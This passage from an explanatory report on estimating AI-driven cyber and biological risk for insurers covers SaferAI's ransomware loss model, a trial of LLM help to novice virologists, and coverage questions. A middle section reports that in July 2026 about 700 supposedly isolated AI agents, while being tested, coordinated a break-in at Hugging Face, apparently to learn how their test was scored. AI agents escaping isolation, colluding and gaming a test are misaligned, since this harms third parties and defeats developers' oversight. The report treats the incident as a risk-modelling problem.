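To estimate the number of such gangs, Murray and colleagues start with about 700 affiliates, the criminal customers of ransomware operators, and assume that 200 of these are ten-person gangs. They estimate that 40% of the gangs target companies of this size, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those get in through a software flaw. This leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range of one to 40.

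The number of attacks a gang attempts each year is estimated in three ways. A gang's working hours allow about 150, past successes per criminal imply 350, and the income needed to keep a gang together implies 400. The final estimate is 200.

A gang must then complete every step of the attack. The table gives the most likely value for each step without AI, and the simulated experts' most likely value with the best AI of October 2025. The last row is the product of the other rows.

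| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Break in through a software flaw | 60% | 66% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 61% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 76% |
| Map the network | 85% | 81% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 70% |
| Gather the data | 90% | 90% |
| Stay in contact with the malware | 90% | 93% |
| Send the data out | 85% | 91% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% | 82% |
| Complete all nine | 6.4% | 11.0% |

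A successful attack costs the victim an average of $165,000 in ransom (a 30% chance of paying $550,000) and $650,000 in recovery, or about $0.8 million in total. The yearly loss without AI is 10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million, or about $102 million.

With AI, the simulated experts' most likely values are 12 gangs, 215 attempts per gang and a cost of about $915,000, and the same multiplication gives a total loss of about $260 million. In these estimates, AI raises the chance of success at any one step by no more than 11 percentage points, but it raises the chance of completing all nine steps by about 70% and the total loss by about 150%.

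SaferAI's own simulation draws every factor from its range. It gives a most likely loss of $103 million with AI, and a 5th-to-95th percentile range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. In a skewed distribution like this one, the most likely total is well below the product of the most likely inputs. The upper end of the range is about 200 times the lower end. The range describes the experts' uncertainty about the average yearly loss, so the $1.7 billion is not a 1-in-20-year loss. Murray and colleagues note that their method deals poorly with rare, very costly attacks, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount, which an exceedance probability curve shows.

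The number of successful attacks is one of the weaker parts of the estimate. LockBit, once the most active ransomware operator, had about 190 affiliates and more than 2,500 victims in four years, or 3.3 victims per affiliate per year. In SaferAI's model, each gang makes 12.8 successful attacks a year. That is about four times too high if an affiliate is a whole gang, but too low if an affiliate is one person, because a ten-person gang would then have 33 victims a year.

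The team compared the ransom part of its estimate with an outside figure. If all of the roughly 3,000 criminals in the business earned as much as the modelled gangs, victims would pay about $600 million a year in ransom, close to the $813 million that the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis counted for 2024. This supports the ransom part, but that is only a fifth of the modelled cost. The rest comes from a survey of companies' recovery costs.

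### An attack with no human attacker

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR found that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test was scored.

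The July attack was a missing event, because none of SaferAI's nine scenarios resembles it. The scenarios range from phishing emails sent by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. A person or group chooses to attack in every one. Murray and colleagues built the list by combining types of attacker, target and method, then favoured combinations that were realistic and had often occurred.

SaferAI's report deliberately leaves out the loss of control over autonomous systems. Its title limits it to misuse, and its introduction names loss of control as a different risk. Modelling firms similarly left out the tsunami off Tohoku, though scientists had considered it. Estimates from the insurance industry have the same gap to some extent, since Guy Carpenter's analysts expect AI mainly to make existing kinds of attack more frequent and more severe.

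SaferAI could not easily add the event to its list, because its method estimates how much AI multiplies an existing risk. Before AI agents existed, there was no risk of them attacking companies on their own, so the method has nothing to multiply. Murray and colleagues say that entirely new threats would need a different approach. A modeller would have to estimate how many such tests developers run, how often agents escape from them, and what the agents do next. Only the developers have good data on the first two.

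The sampling procedure in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* should be more likely to find such an event, since it starts from the AI system and does not need a human attacker. But an assessor in 2025 might still not have thought of hundreds of agents cooperating. A survey question about a final outcome, such as 100,000 deaths, avoids part of the problem because the scenario doesn't have to be on a list, though forecasters can still overlook a cause when they estimate the probability.

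### Forecasts that have an outcome

A laboratory trial has tested one set of forecasts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to carry out tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher or written protocols. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading LLMs of mid-2025, with their safety filters switched off. The main measure was the share who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

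*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports predictions that 77 people made before the result was known. Thirty were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts, 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. The table gives the median forecasts and the actual results. The last column is the third column divided by the second.

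| | Completed with internet only | Completed with LLMs as well | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecast for the internet group was reasonable. Five of the 76 participants succeeded, and if the true chance of success were the forecast 12%, five or fewer would succeed about 9% of the time. The forecast for the LLM group was clearly wrong. Four of the 77 participants succeeded, and at the forecast 27%, the probability of four or fewer successes is about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it is about 0.4%. This is a frequency error, and the trial revealed it within months because each participant was a separate test of the same probability.

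The forecasters probably overestimated how much LLMs help, though the trial does not rule out a doubling of the success rate. They expected LLMs to multiply the rate by about 2.25, and the measured ratio was 0.8. But only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecast. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

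Parry and colleagues conclude that the virologists did worst of the three groups. The virologists did forecast success rates worst, badly overestimating what novices could do, but they judged the effect of the LLMs fairly well. Their forecasts imply a ratio of 1.3, closer to the pooled estimate than the superforecasters' 2.0. The effect of the LLMs matters more for estimating the risk that AI adds. With only 17 virologists, however, their closer estimate could be chance.

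In the trial, 69% of the LLM group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, and more of the LLM group's members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. For DNA assembly, the LLMs often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The LLMs in the trial came from a generation that already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Parry and colleagues say that scores on such tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected. People have tended to underestimate how quickly AI passes tests, and in this trial they overestimated how much it helps in a laboratory. These two errors partly cancel in estimates that infer harm from test scores, such as the 1.5% epidemic risk and SaferAI's figures. Murray and colleagues would prefer trials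 that compare attackers with and without AI, but they consider such trials expensive and sometimes impossible, and nobody could run one on a state's espionage agency.

The forecasters had also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or causes $1 trillion in damage. After they learned the trial's result, the median estimate fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The middle half of the original answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. The 15 people whose trial forecasts were most accurate initially gave a median of 0.18%, but accuracy on the trial is weak evidence of who is right about the outbreak, because those estimates cannot be scored.

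Fifty years without an outbreak would also not settle whether the yearly chance is 0.3% or 1.5%, because such a run would be only 1.8 times as likely at the lower rate.

### Who would pay

None of these estimates measures what insurers would pay. SaferAI counts the victims' costs, and the epidemic surveys count deaths or total damage. Insurers paid about 30% of the economic loss from NotPetya and less than 2% of the loss from WannaCry. Applied to the $102 million ransomware estimate, NotPetya's share gives an insured loss of about $30 million, and WannaCry's gives less than about $2 million.

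An attack by AI agents during testing would raise new coverage questions for insurers. A terrorism backstop would probably not apply, because the agents would not have meant to coerce a population or influence a government. War exclusions should not apply either, since no state would be behind the attack. The harder question is whether it would count as an attack or an accident under the victim's cyber policy. Some policies cover "malicious" acts, and a court might have to decide whether an act can be malicious when no person intended it.

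Whether the event counts as an accidental failure or an attack could change the payment considerably, because insurers often set a lower limit for accidental failures. The victim could also sue the developer, whose liability insurer might argue over whether the acts of 700 agents are one occurrence or many. The World Trade Center's insurers went to court over whether the 2001 attacks were one occurrence or two.

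The main payers in a large epidemic are clearer. Insurers have excluded disease from many property and event policies since 2020, so life insurers, governments and uninsured businesses would bear most of the cost.

### Trials and logs against fast change

AI risk estimates have one large advantage over catastrophe models, because researchers can run experiments instead of waiting centuries for data. Researchers would need roughly 340 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of novices' success from 5% to 10%. Such a study would be more than four times the size of the trial, but it would still take only months. The forecasters have already predicted that 7% of an LLM group would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Smaller effects would still be impractical to detect, since distinguishing 7% from 5% would take about 1,700 people in each group.

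Developers can also record what their systems do. METR could count the agents and messages in the July attack, whereas a terrorism modeller can't count the plots that never became public. If developers release a system to a small group first, they can compare its behaviour with their forecasts before releasing it more widely. By the rule of three, a million recorded sessions without a break-in would suggest a rate below about three per million. But a billion later sessions could still produce up to about 3,000 break-ins. The calculation also assumes that sessions are independent, but in the July attack hundreds of agents acted together.

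AI systems also change faster than any peril insurers have modelled. A leading AI model from early 2025 solved about 20% of the tasks in Cybench, and one available by October solved about 60%. The highest setting in SaferAI's risk models is a system that solves every task in two tests, so the estimated loss is the same for that system and for a much more capable one. Hong and colleagues measured what novices could do with the LLMs available one summer, after four hours of training in using them. Later LLMs may help novices more, and people may get better at using them.

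Attackers and defenders also adapt. Murray and colleagues leave out how companies might use AI to defend themselves, so their estimates could be too high. They also assume that criminals can get round an AI developer's safeguards, so better safeguards would lower the risk. On the attackers' side, the ransomware group Cl0p, once known for both encrypting and stealing data, increasingly only steals it.

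The baseline is unstable even without AI. According to the survey that SaferAI used for recovery costs, the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack, across companies of all sizes, fell by over 40% in one year, from more than $2.7 million in 2024 to about $1.5 million in 2025. The simulated experts expected AI to raise the cost of an attack by about 12%, so an analyst could not tell from yearly costs alone whether they were right.
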